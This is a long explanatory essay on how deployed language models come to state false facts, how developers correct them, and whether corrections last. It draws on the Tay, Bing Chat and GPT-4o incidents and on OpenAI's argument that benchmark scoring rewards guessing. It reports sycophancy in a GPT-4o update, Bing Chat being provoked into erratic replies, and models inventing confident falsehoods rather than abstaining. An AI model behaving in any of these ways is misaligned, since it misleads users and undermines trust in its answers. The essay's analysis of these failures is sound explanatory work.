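# How factual errors in deployed language models are reported and corrected, and whether the corrections last

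## How a language model comes to state false things, and what can be changed after release

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. People now ask them questions they used to take to an encyclopaedia, a search engine or a colleague. Some of the answers are false, and false answers usually read as smoothly as true ones. Developers repair some of these errors after release. They also publish error rates that fall from one version to the next, and often describe the fall as the system learning or improving. Whether an error has gone, become rarer or turned up somewhere else depends on how it arose and on which part of the product the developer changed.

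### How the model arrives at a sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. An answer of a few hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. Most products pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

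The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model gets only examples of fluent language, with no false statements labelled as such. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. After release, everyone who uses that version uses the same weights, and using the model does not change them.

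Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of Marta Ellingvik, an invented organist whose name appears in the training text only in two concert programmes. The model was trained on millions of biographies in which a date follows the words "was born on", so it assigns nearly all of the probability to a date. The programmes are from the 1980s, which makes a birth year around 1950 more likely than one around 1850. Nothing in the training text indicates the day or month, so the model spreads the probability thinly over the calendar. The software picks "14", then "March", then "1951", and the user reads that Marta Ellingvik was born on 14 March 1951. The sentence looks the same as one about Bach, whose birthday is well documented. If the user asks again, the answer may be 2 October.

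When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot about Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the company's work on such errors, it gave three different birthdays and three different titles for his doctoral dissertation, all wrong. OpenAI says models give a date instead of answering "I don't know" because of how developers train and grade them. An early error can also lead to others, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of a biography in which the model calls a lawyer a doctor in the first line and then invents a medical career to match.

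### Four classes of error

A factual error is a false statement about the world in a model's answer. For the question of correction, the most useful definition of a hallucination is a false statement that a model produces fluently and presents as true. An answer of "I don't know" is neither, and is usually called an abstention. Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 research papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Two published hallucination rates may well measure different things, since one may include hedged guesses that the other excludes.

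Factual errors also differ in kind, which affects how they can be repaired. Ellingvik's birthday is an invention, a plausible date that the model produced to fill a gap. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stock example from the literature, the claim that in 1885 hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed.

Some of a model's false statements are outdated facts, which were true when someone wrote them down. Training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so a model whose text ends in May will go on naming a prime minister who lost office in June. Since this is not a failure of learning, *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) exempts events after the cutoff from its standard, which is that a model should correctly answer any factual question its training text covers.

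In a misreading, the model contradicts correct information it was given. For example, a user supplies an article reporting that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model writes in its summary that the regulator rejected the vaccine. A summary that added a Chinese trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, would be closer to invention, even though the model had a source.

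The last class covers errors in reasoning or counting, where the model has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion from them. For example, a model may correctly say that someone was born in January 1951 and died in December 2009, then give the age at death as 61. Miscounting the letters in a word also belongs to this class. Counting letters is difficult for a language model because it receives text as tokens rather than letters.

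Models also commonly repeat popular misconceptions because their training text is full of them. These errors fit none of the four categories well, though they resemble outdated facts in that the model faithfully reproduces text that is wrong. Surveys classify errors differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, divides them into conflicts with world knowledge and unfaithfulness to the input. That division is reasonable, but it groups the error about Ellingvik's birthday with the one about the former prime minister, and the two need quite different repairs.

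### The quarrel over the word

Researchers who worked on sharpening blurred photographs of faces first used "hallucination" as a compliment, for a program's ability to add detail that the input did not contain, according to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*. With chatbots, the word came to mean a fault, and people began to object to the term.

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) objected to the term "hallucination" on medical grounds, because a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus and a language model has no senses. They preferred "confabulation", the psychiatric term for made-up detail that fills a gap in memory without any intention to deceive, though they granted that fewer people know the word. NIST, the United States' standards agency, adopted the term in its *Artificial Intelligence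 Risk Management Framework* (2024), which lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI and defines it broadly to include false content, departures from the input and self-contradiction.

Researchers use the newer word, "confabulation", inconsistently, though. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) reserves it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets and gives the right protein on one run and a similar but wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, an answer that stays wrong however the question is phrased. The sotorasib case would belong in their other category, "semantic illusion".

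Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow rejected both terms in 2024 and proposed "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Their best argument is that a model does nothing unusual when it states a falsehood, since the same computation produces true sentences. They say "hallucination" therefore wrongly suggests a malfunction and leads engineers to look for the wrong repair. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replied that models can bullshit in this sense but need not, given appropriate guardrails. The philosophers seem right about the model alone, since the same process produces both Bach's birthday and Ellingvik's. But the public uses models with many other components built around them, and Fisher's reply is stronger for those systems. "Hallucination" has remained the common word.

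### Where a developer can intervene after release

A developer can change a released model's answers in six ways. A new version, fine-tuning and a direct edit all change the model's weights. Hidden instructions and retrieval change what goes into the model, and an output filter changes what comes out, without altering the weights. The times below are rough estimates, and testing often takes longer than making the change.

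Replacing the model is the slowest and most thorough option. In such an update, the developer trains a new version, typically on later text and with revised fine-tuning, and releases it under the same product name. This takes months if the developer starts from pretraining, but can be faster if it builds on an existing pretrained model. Any answer may change, including correct ones. If the new version does worse than the old one on some measure, the decline is called a regression.

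Fine-tuning the current model takes days or weeks. It is better suited to changing general behavior than to correcting single facts. For example, a developer can train the model on questions it should answer with "I don't know." But all topics share the same weights, so training on a narrow set of examples can worsen answers on other topics. Lamba and colleagues list poor fine-tuning among the causes of hallucination, and cite Llama models (Meta's family of open models) that occasionally invented legal sources after fine-tuning on small collections of legal text.

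Knowledge editing is the most local way to change a model's weights. An engineer alters selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Computing the edit can take minutes or less, but finding out what else it changed takes longer.

The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. A developer can rewrite it within hours, and the new text applies to every new conversation at once. It can state facts directly, though only a limited number fit, or it can ask the model to answer in a different way. Kim and colleagues tested the effects of rewording and instructions on factual questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took the questions that a model had got wrong and tried other wordings, answer-only instructions and different token-sampling settings, none of which added information.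 For 62% of these questions, at least one variant produced the right answer. For 36%, none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", this second group shrank to 4%, nearly all of the drop coming from questions where the model now expressed uncertainty.

That is a large effect for one line of text, but the counting method exaggerates it. A question no longer counted as stubborn if the model expressed doubt under just one condition, so the figures do not show that the models reliably admit ignorance. Both models are also far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots.

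Retrieval means fetching documents, often by web search, and giving them to the model to answer from. Building it into a product takes substantial engineering, but afterwards a fact can change as soon as somebody updates a web page and the search engine picks up the new text. Retrieval is the obvious remedy for outdated facts and helps with some invented ones, but the model can misread the documents. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, only methods that brought in outside knowledge clearly reduced the stubborn errors, and even they corrected only about a fifth of those they detected. The researchers suspect that these methods often fail to supply the specific knowledge that was missing.

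An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it and can block or replace it. Developers can add a simple one, such as a list of forbidden names or phrases, within hours. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is as likely as before to generate the false sentence. The filter may also block true sentences that contain the same words.

### What a user's correction changes

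If a user tells the chatbot that Ellingvik was born in 1949, it will probably apologize and repeat that year. This happens because the correction is now part of the text from which the model predicts its next reply, and an apology followed by the corrected date is a very likely continuation. A mistaken correction may well get the same apology. A new conversation does not include that text, and the weights have not changed, so the model is as likely as before to answer March 1951.

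Some products keep a memory between conversations. The software stores a note, for instance that the user gave 1949 as Ellingvik's birth year, and inserts it into that user's later conversations, where it works like a system prompt. The note doesn't change the answers other users get. A correction can change the model's weights only if the developer collects conversations or complaints and trains on them. This training affects a later version of the model, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular fact will be corrected.

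### Three degrees of correction

The narrowest correction removes one error. The product now gives the right date for Ellingvik, or no date, and treats every other obscure organist as before. Asking the original question again is a poor test of whether the correction worked. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, among the wrongly answered questions that at least one rewording could fix, the typical one was answered correctly in only 13 to 17% of rewordings, so a single answer, right or wrong, may be luck. They found that their labels became fairly stable at about ten rewordings. A fair check on a corrected fact would need roughly that many, in fresh conversations.

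Claiming to have made a whole class of errors less frequent is a larger claim than claiming to have corrected one error. The model still invents things, but in fewer answers, and any given question may still get a false one. Showing the reduction requires a set of questions that the developer did not fix individually, and the same method of counting errors before and after the change. The claim-level error rate is the share of single claims that are false, and the response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one false claim. These rates can differ widely. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with twenty claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Shorter answers would lower the response-level rate without making any single claim more reliable.

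Removing a class of errors means that the model no longer makes errors of that kind, on old questions or new ones. This has happened with simpler errors than the four above. OpenAI notes that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket unclosed, because spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns and such errors disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a larger model cannot work it out from other birthdays. A model could still stop inventing such facts if it abstained whenever it didn't know them, and OpenAI bases its claim that hallucinations are not inevitable on this possibility.

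## Tay, Bing Chat and GPT-4o: three incidents described as lessons learned

When a company repairs a chatbot after a public failure, it often says that it or the product has learned something. Three incidents show how widely the meaning of "learned" can vary. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day of releasing it. In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT.

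Tay posted abuse, Bing Chat became erratic in long conversations, and the GPT-4o update flattered people. None of these was mainly a factual failure, but complaints about factual errors reach developers by much the same routes as complaints about behavior, and in these cases the companies disclosed at least part of what they did with the complaints.

### Four meanings of one word

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) quotes a technical definition of learning from a 1997 book by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A program learns from experience E if its performance on a class of tasks T, measured by P, improves with E. Training a language model easily fits this definition. E is the training text, T is predicting the next token, and P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

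Learning in this sense is always relative to a measure, P. A model that improves on P has learned, even if it gets worse at something P leaves out. When OpenAI publishes lower error rates for a new version of ChatGPT, it is claiming that the model has learned in this sense, and the value of that claim depends on how good the measure is.

The weights of ChatGPT and similar chatbots don't change from day to day because of conversations with users, though many people probably picture a program that changes as they use it. Berger and colleagues distinguish training that ends before release from learning that continues afterwards. Search engines do the latter when they use records of people's clicks to improve the ranking of results.

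A chatbot can also seem to have learned when it is only using the earlier conversation or a stored note, neither of which changes its answers to other users.

The people who build the product can learn too. They read complaints, look for a cause and release a changed version.

One way to tell these apart is by who gets the corrected answer and when. Suppose a user corrects the birth year the chatbot gives for Marta Ellingvik, the invented organist. If another user gets the corrected year an hour later, something all users share has changed. If only the first user gets it, the software has kept the correction in the conversation or in a note. If everyone gets it three months later, with a new version, either somebody at the company acted on the complaint or the new training text happened to contain the right year.

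### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay to study what they called conversational training, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay replied to people on Twitter in the style of a 19-year-old woman. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and that the experience would become more personal.

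Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and xenophobic remarks, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologized for the tweets and wrote that Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

It is unclear whether Tay learned from what people wrote to it, though the usual story is that it did. Harvard's case write-up, *TayTweets with Trolls*, describes Tay as learning live, using people's responses to refine its conversational model, but Microsoft's apology did not confirm this. The promise of a more personal experience would also fit a program that stored something about each user without changing its general behavior. A program that merely echoed or continued the text in front of it could have posted much of the same abuse without changing at all. IBTimes UK joked that Tay had learned "a little too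 much, too fast". That may be right, but Microsoft did not disclose enough to establish it.

Tay is the only one of the three products whose maker advertised it as getting smarter through conversation, and it shows the problem with using conversation to correct errors. If users' messages change the answers that everyone gets, pranks can change them just as corrections can. The program would need some independent way to tell the two apart, and for an obscure fact such as Ellingvik's birthday there may be none. Developers therefore have good reason to filter what users write before the model trains on it.

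Withdrawing Tay stopped its offensive tweets completely, because it stopped all of its tweets. Whatever learning Lee promised was for Microsoft's staff to do.

### Bing Chat, February 2023

Bing Chat was a language model that could draw on Bing's search results. A little over a week after opening it to a limited group of testers, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, subtitled "Learning from our first week", which covered tests with people in more than 169 countries. Microsoft wrote that 71% of testers had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up. This measures approval and is weak evidence of accuracy, since someone who doesn't check a false answer may give it a thumbs-up because it reads well.

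Microsoft said Bing Chat had trouble with questions that needed very recent data, such as live sports scores. For questions with a definite answer, such as a number from a company's financial report, it planned to send the model four times as much "grounding data", meaning source material for it to answer from. It was also considering a switch between precision and creativity, which it later added with settings called Precise, Balanced and Creative. Both changes act on the model's input or settings, so they could work without retraining the model or having it learn from the testers.

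Bing Chat drew attention for problems in long conversations. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, it could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) mentions researchers and journalists who got it to turn "emotional" or reveal internal information. Microsoft suggested that these problems arose because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes picked up the user's tone.

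Both explanations make sense, because the model predicts each reply from the whole conversation so far. After twenty exchanges, that text includes many old questions and much of the model's own writing. If the last ten exchanges were hostile, another hostile reply is likely. The conversation had changed Bing Chat's behavior only in the way that any conversation's text does, and Microsoft needed to stop that change.

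On 17 February Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. This was its first repair based on what it had learned in the first week. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, subtitled "Updates to Chat", explained that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the earlier text so that the model "won't get confused".

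The cap meant that fewer conversations could reach the length at which the trouble began, but it did not change the model's tendency to go wrong in long ones. It also inconvenienced anyone with a legitimate reason to ask a sixth question. Microsoft began loosening the cap within days, to six turns per session and 60 a day, according to Neowin's *Microsoft expands new Bing chat limits, with major improvements coming Thursday*. It later raised the limits to 10 and 120, and then, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, to 15 and 150.

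Microsoft had first reported trouble in chats of fifteen questions. By the time it raised the cap, it may have fixed the underlying problem or decided that the remaining failures were tolerable. The rising cap alone doesn't show which, because the two February posts give no rate of bad replies to compare with a later figure.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

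OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account, including how the company trains its updates. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

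The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift, but it did not say how much of the effect came from the buttons. It had also seen a user's stored memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

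By Mitchell's definition the model had learned, because P now included users' approval and the small group who tried the update before release seemed to like it. But the measure was flawed, because a thumbs-down does not identify the false sentence in an answer or show that the user was right. Suppose a user is convinced that Ellingvik was born in 1949, and ChatGPT correctly replies that it has no reliable date for her. The user may well click thumbs-down. Another user gets the invented date in March 1951, cannot check it, and clicks thumbs-up. Training on those two clicks would push the model towards inventing birth dates.

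Most of OpenAI's tests of the update before release went well. Results were generally good on its offline evaluations, which are standard sets of questions and tasks, and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. But none of the tests required for release specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as the training had, so it could miss the same problems.

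Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the updated GPT-4o's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impression against good test results, decided to release the update, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track overall progress rather than to block releases, which matters more for factual errors than the flattery does. It could therefore have released a version that invented more facts than its predecessor if that version did well in other respects. After the rollback, the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, list known limitations when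 it announces updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a version early.

In a blog note of the same title, Willison (2025) was much happier with this post than with OpenAI's first, which he had found "relatively thin". He compared it to a good outage postmortem, the analysis that engineers write after a service fails. The comparison is apt because the lessons of a postmortem are learned by the engineers rather than by the system that failed.

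The GPT-4o rollback restored the old weights without any new training, so whatever errors the old version made came back too. It presumably also removed newer data that might have corrected some outdated facts. The rollback ended the sudden excess of flattery but did not eliminate sycophancy in general. A later retest of published failures found that one form of it, praise that follows the user's stated preference, has grown stronger in newer models.

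### Why say "learning"?

One innocent explanation is that "learned" is a standard technical term. The field is called machine learning, one of its main methods is reinforcement learning, and an engineer who says a model learned something may mean only that its score went up.

Technical habit explains rather little here, because the companies use "learning" mostly about themselves, not their models. In the post on Bing's first week, it always refers to Microsoft's staff, from the title to a list of "our learnings". OpenAI's long account has a section called "What we're learning" and, apart from the phrase "reinforcement learning", uses the word only about OpenAI. It describes what happened to the model in drier words such as "train" and "update". Technical habit doesn't explain Tay's slogan either, since "smarter" is not a technical term.

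The word also fits a policy of releasing a product early and revising it in use. Microsoft stated this policy in 2023, when it wrote that work on a product like Bing Chat "can't be done solely in the lab". In a post a few days after the cap, it again thanked users for feedback that was helping it learn and improve. OpenAI argued similarly in 2025 that its tests cannot catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. The speed of the repairs is consistent with this policy. Microsoft restricted Bing Chat in its second week, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt two days after completing the release.

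The policy justifies the failures themselves, though, as well as the description of them as lessons, only if release reveals things that the company could not have found out beforehand. Bing Chat may meet this condition, because some testers talked to it for two hours at a stretch and others used it for entertainment, which Microsoft had not fully envisioned. But Microsoft could have tested long conversations itself before release.

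The GPT-4o incident is a poor example of a lesson that could only be learned from public use. OpenAI already knew of the risk, was researching related problems and had heard doubts from its own testers. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it was not treating the update as a public experiment. Several of its remedies, such as early trials with volunteers and giving more weight to expert testers, are ways to find faults before release.

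Release-and-revise still seems the best explanation of the wording in 2023 and 2025, because it matches what the companies did and who they said was learning. A less flattering possibility is that talk of learning makes people more forgiving of errors, and psychologists have tested a similar idea.

### Experiments on trust

The experiments build on Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a person. Earlier writers had suggested that one reason for this aversion is a belief that algorithms cannot learn. If so, showing people an algorithm that improves should win back some of their trust.

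Berger and colleagues tested this with 452 people recruited online in the United States. Participants imagined managing a call center and estimated how many calls it would get on a given day from information such as the date, recent sales and whether a promotion was running. After eight practice rounds, they did a ninth that affected their pay, in which they made an estimate, saw an adviser's and could revise their own. The adviser was either an "industry expert" or a piece of "prediction software". Some participants had seen the adviser's estimates and the true numbers throughout the practice rounds. For some of these participants, the adviser's errors shrank from round to round, and for others the errors went up and down without a trend.

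The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 5,000 calls, sees advice of 5,400 and settles on 5,200 has a weight of 50%. The averages were as follows.

| Adviser | Record not seen | Record seen, no improvement | Record seen, steady improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
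| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Prediction software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

People who had watched the software make mistakes without improving relied on it far less than people who had never seen its record. Seeing the software improve restored most of the lost reliance. The difference between 39.9% and 63.6% was statistically significant, but the difference between human and software advisers that did not improve was only marginally significant.

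The improving software had a larger average error over the eight rounds, 6.3% against 5.5%, but the result probably doesn't mean that impressions outweighed accuracy. The improving adviser's error fell from 12% in the first round to 4.5% in the last, where it matched the other adviser's, and it was already the more accurate of the two in the sixth and seventh rounds. Anyone who expected the trend to continue had a decent reason to trust it. The participants were responding to improvement they had seen for themselves, which is close to learning in Mitchell's sense, so they didn't need to be told that the software could learn.

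In one of the seven studies in *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022), 300 people chose either a psychologist or an algorithm to assess somebody's personality, with a possible one-dollar bonus for picking the more accurate one. Among those who knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose it. Among those who read that it had been right 80% of the time, 50.5% did. A third group read that it had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year, and 66.3% chose it.

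A weakness of this comparison is that participants may have read the percentages as running totals. On that reading, if the algorithm made about the same number of assessments each month, it must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year to bring the whole year up to 80%. Those participants had reason to think the improving algorithm was better than the one with a flat 80%.

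Another study avoids the problem because it changed only the program's name. Two hundred people looked at a work of art and chose whether to estimate its quality themselves or let a program do it, with a ten-cent bonus for accuracy. When the researchers called the program an "algorithm", 43.6% let it make the estimate, compared with 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". Participants had no information about how well it performed under either name.

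That is a large effect for two words and a trivial decision. The effect was smaller when Reich and colleagues used a slower rate of improvement, in a study of 800 people choosing between an art curator and an algorithm. On a scale from 0 for the curator to 100 for the algorithm, evidence of improvement raised the average from about 41 to 48, so people still leaned slightly towards the curator.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports a similar result from five studies with 1,167 participants, who could earn money in financial or healthcare tasks. They used algorithms with a "learning" label more than algorithms without one. The evidence for chatbots is less direct. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which people preferred a system called an "algorithm" to one called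 a "chatbot". The studies did not test whether people would be more willing to use a chatbot if it were called a learning system.

The experiments by Berger, Reich and their colleagues measured whether people would trust or use an adviser for another decision, which is not quite the same as forgiveness. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied how consumers respond to a brand after its algorithm has done harm, and found that consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm used machine learning or seemed human. A company that stresses learning might therefore attract users but lose goodwill after an error.

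The experiments also concern algorithms that learn, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI mostly wrote that their staff were learning. A hurried reader may miss the difference, and the companies may benefit, but neither the posts nor the experiments show that they intended this. They could have had a motive. Reich and colleagues explicitly advise marketers to use the phrase "machine learning", arguing that just about all algorithms on the market are constantly updating and so qualify for it.

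That advice is only partly right for a chatbot built on a language model. Its developer made it with machine learning, so "trained" and "learned from text" are accurate. "We learned from this incident" can be accurate too, and outsiders can partly check it. For OpenAI, they can look for sycophancy tests in later releases and for a launch delayed because of hallucinations. "ChatGPT learns from your feedback" is true only of later versions, and only if OpenAI uses the feedback in training. The April update shows that the model may then learn something users never meant to teach it.

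In a study of online dating, Reich and colleagues told some participants that "with each mistake, the algorithm learns more". This claim is misleading if applied to a chatbot with fixed weights, which doesn't learn from each mistake. Someone who believes it may report that the chatbot gave a wrong birthday and assume that the next person to ask will get the right one.

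## Why models guess: OpenAI's explanation and its proposal to change the scoring

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers train and test their models in ways that keep producing errors such as false birthdays. If they are right, reporting a false birthday does little good. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They posted a first version in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised one in April 2026.

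OpenAI's explanation is partly mathematical and partly about incentives. Pretraining leads models to make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

### From writing statements to judging them

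Intuitively, writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which a language model classifies statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model needs no extra training because it already assigns a probability to every text. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

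The main theorem connects mistakes in sorting with falsehoods in writing:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes contains an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly. The subscript stands for "is it valid".
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| the number of plausible false ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and the total that the training source gives to the same statements.

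The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. The first is to put a falsehood above the cutoff. Each such falsehood has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. The second is to put a true statement below the cutoff. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff the same total probability as the training source does. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because the model gives each one a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

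Suppose someone asks for the birthday (day and month) of Marta Ellingvik, the invented organist. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", which the theorem counts as valid. Assume that the source of the training text always gives her correct birthday, but the training sample happened to miss it. The model then gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it sorts every date as invalid. It is right about the 364 wrong dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No answer is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

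A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. In the example, that model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, which is above the cutoff, but the training source never gives that answer. δ is therefore 1, and the lower bound falls below zero. So a model can avoid the errors only by departing from the text it is supposed to imitate.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. δ measures a much weaker condition, at a single cutoff. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, whenever it is above zero, the model could predict the training text better by simply scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. The 2025 preprint by OpenAI and Georgia Tech reprints a chart showing that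 GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the share of facts that a training text leaves out from the facts that appear in it exactly once. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%.

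Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts whose correct answers are random and independent of one another. With probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training examples, divided by N. min|E_c| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and ln is the natural logarithm.

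Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. The next two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the second of these terms would be nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate would be about 8%. The researchers' rule of thumb, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, is therefore an approximation for very large collections. It is a good approximation, though, because they also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every fact it has seen and guesses the rest, and in this example that model's error rate would be at most about 20%.

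The proof depends on a step in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If an answer is random and the model has never seen it, the answer can be treated as if it were chosen after training finished. Nothing in the training could then have helped, so the model does no better than chance at telling right answers to that question from wrong ones.

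Real facts are less random than this. Kalai and colleagues call the setting "stylized" and cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

The singleton rate doesn't explain every class of error. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Across ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got the right number, 1, by spelling out the word, which took a better method but no new facts.

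Invented references, for which language models are notorious, are harder for the theory to explain. Article titles usually appear many times, on personal pages, in journals and in other articles, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it is a separate explanation, and the theorem does not predict how often it will apply.

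### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers fine-tune their models, which reduces many errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They then compare versions on standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer.

Under this scoring, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher however small p is. On a test of 1,000 birthdays that a model doesn't know, a model that guesses will score about three points and make about 997 false statements, while one that abstains will score zero.

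In mid-2025 the researchers checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But a fair reply with some hallucinations can get 5 or 6 points on WildBench, while a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so an abstention may well score lower than a reply with hallucinations. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

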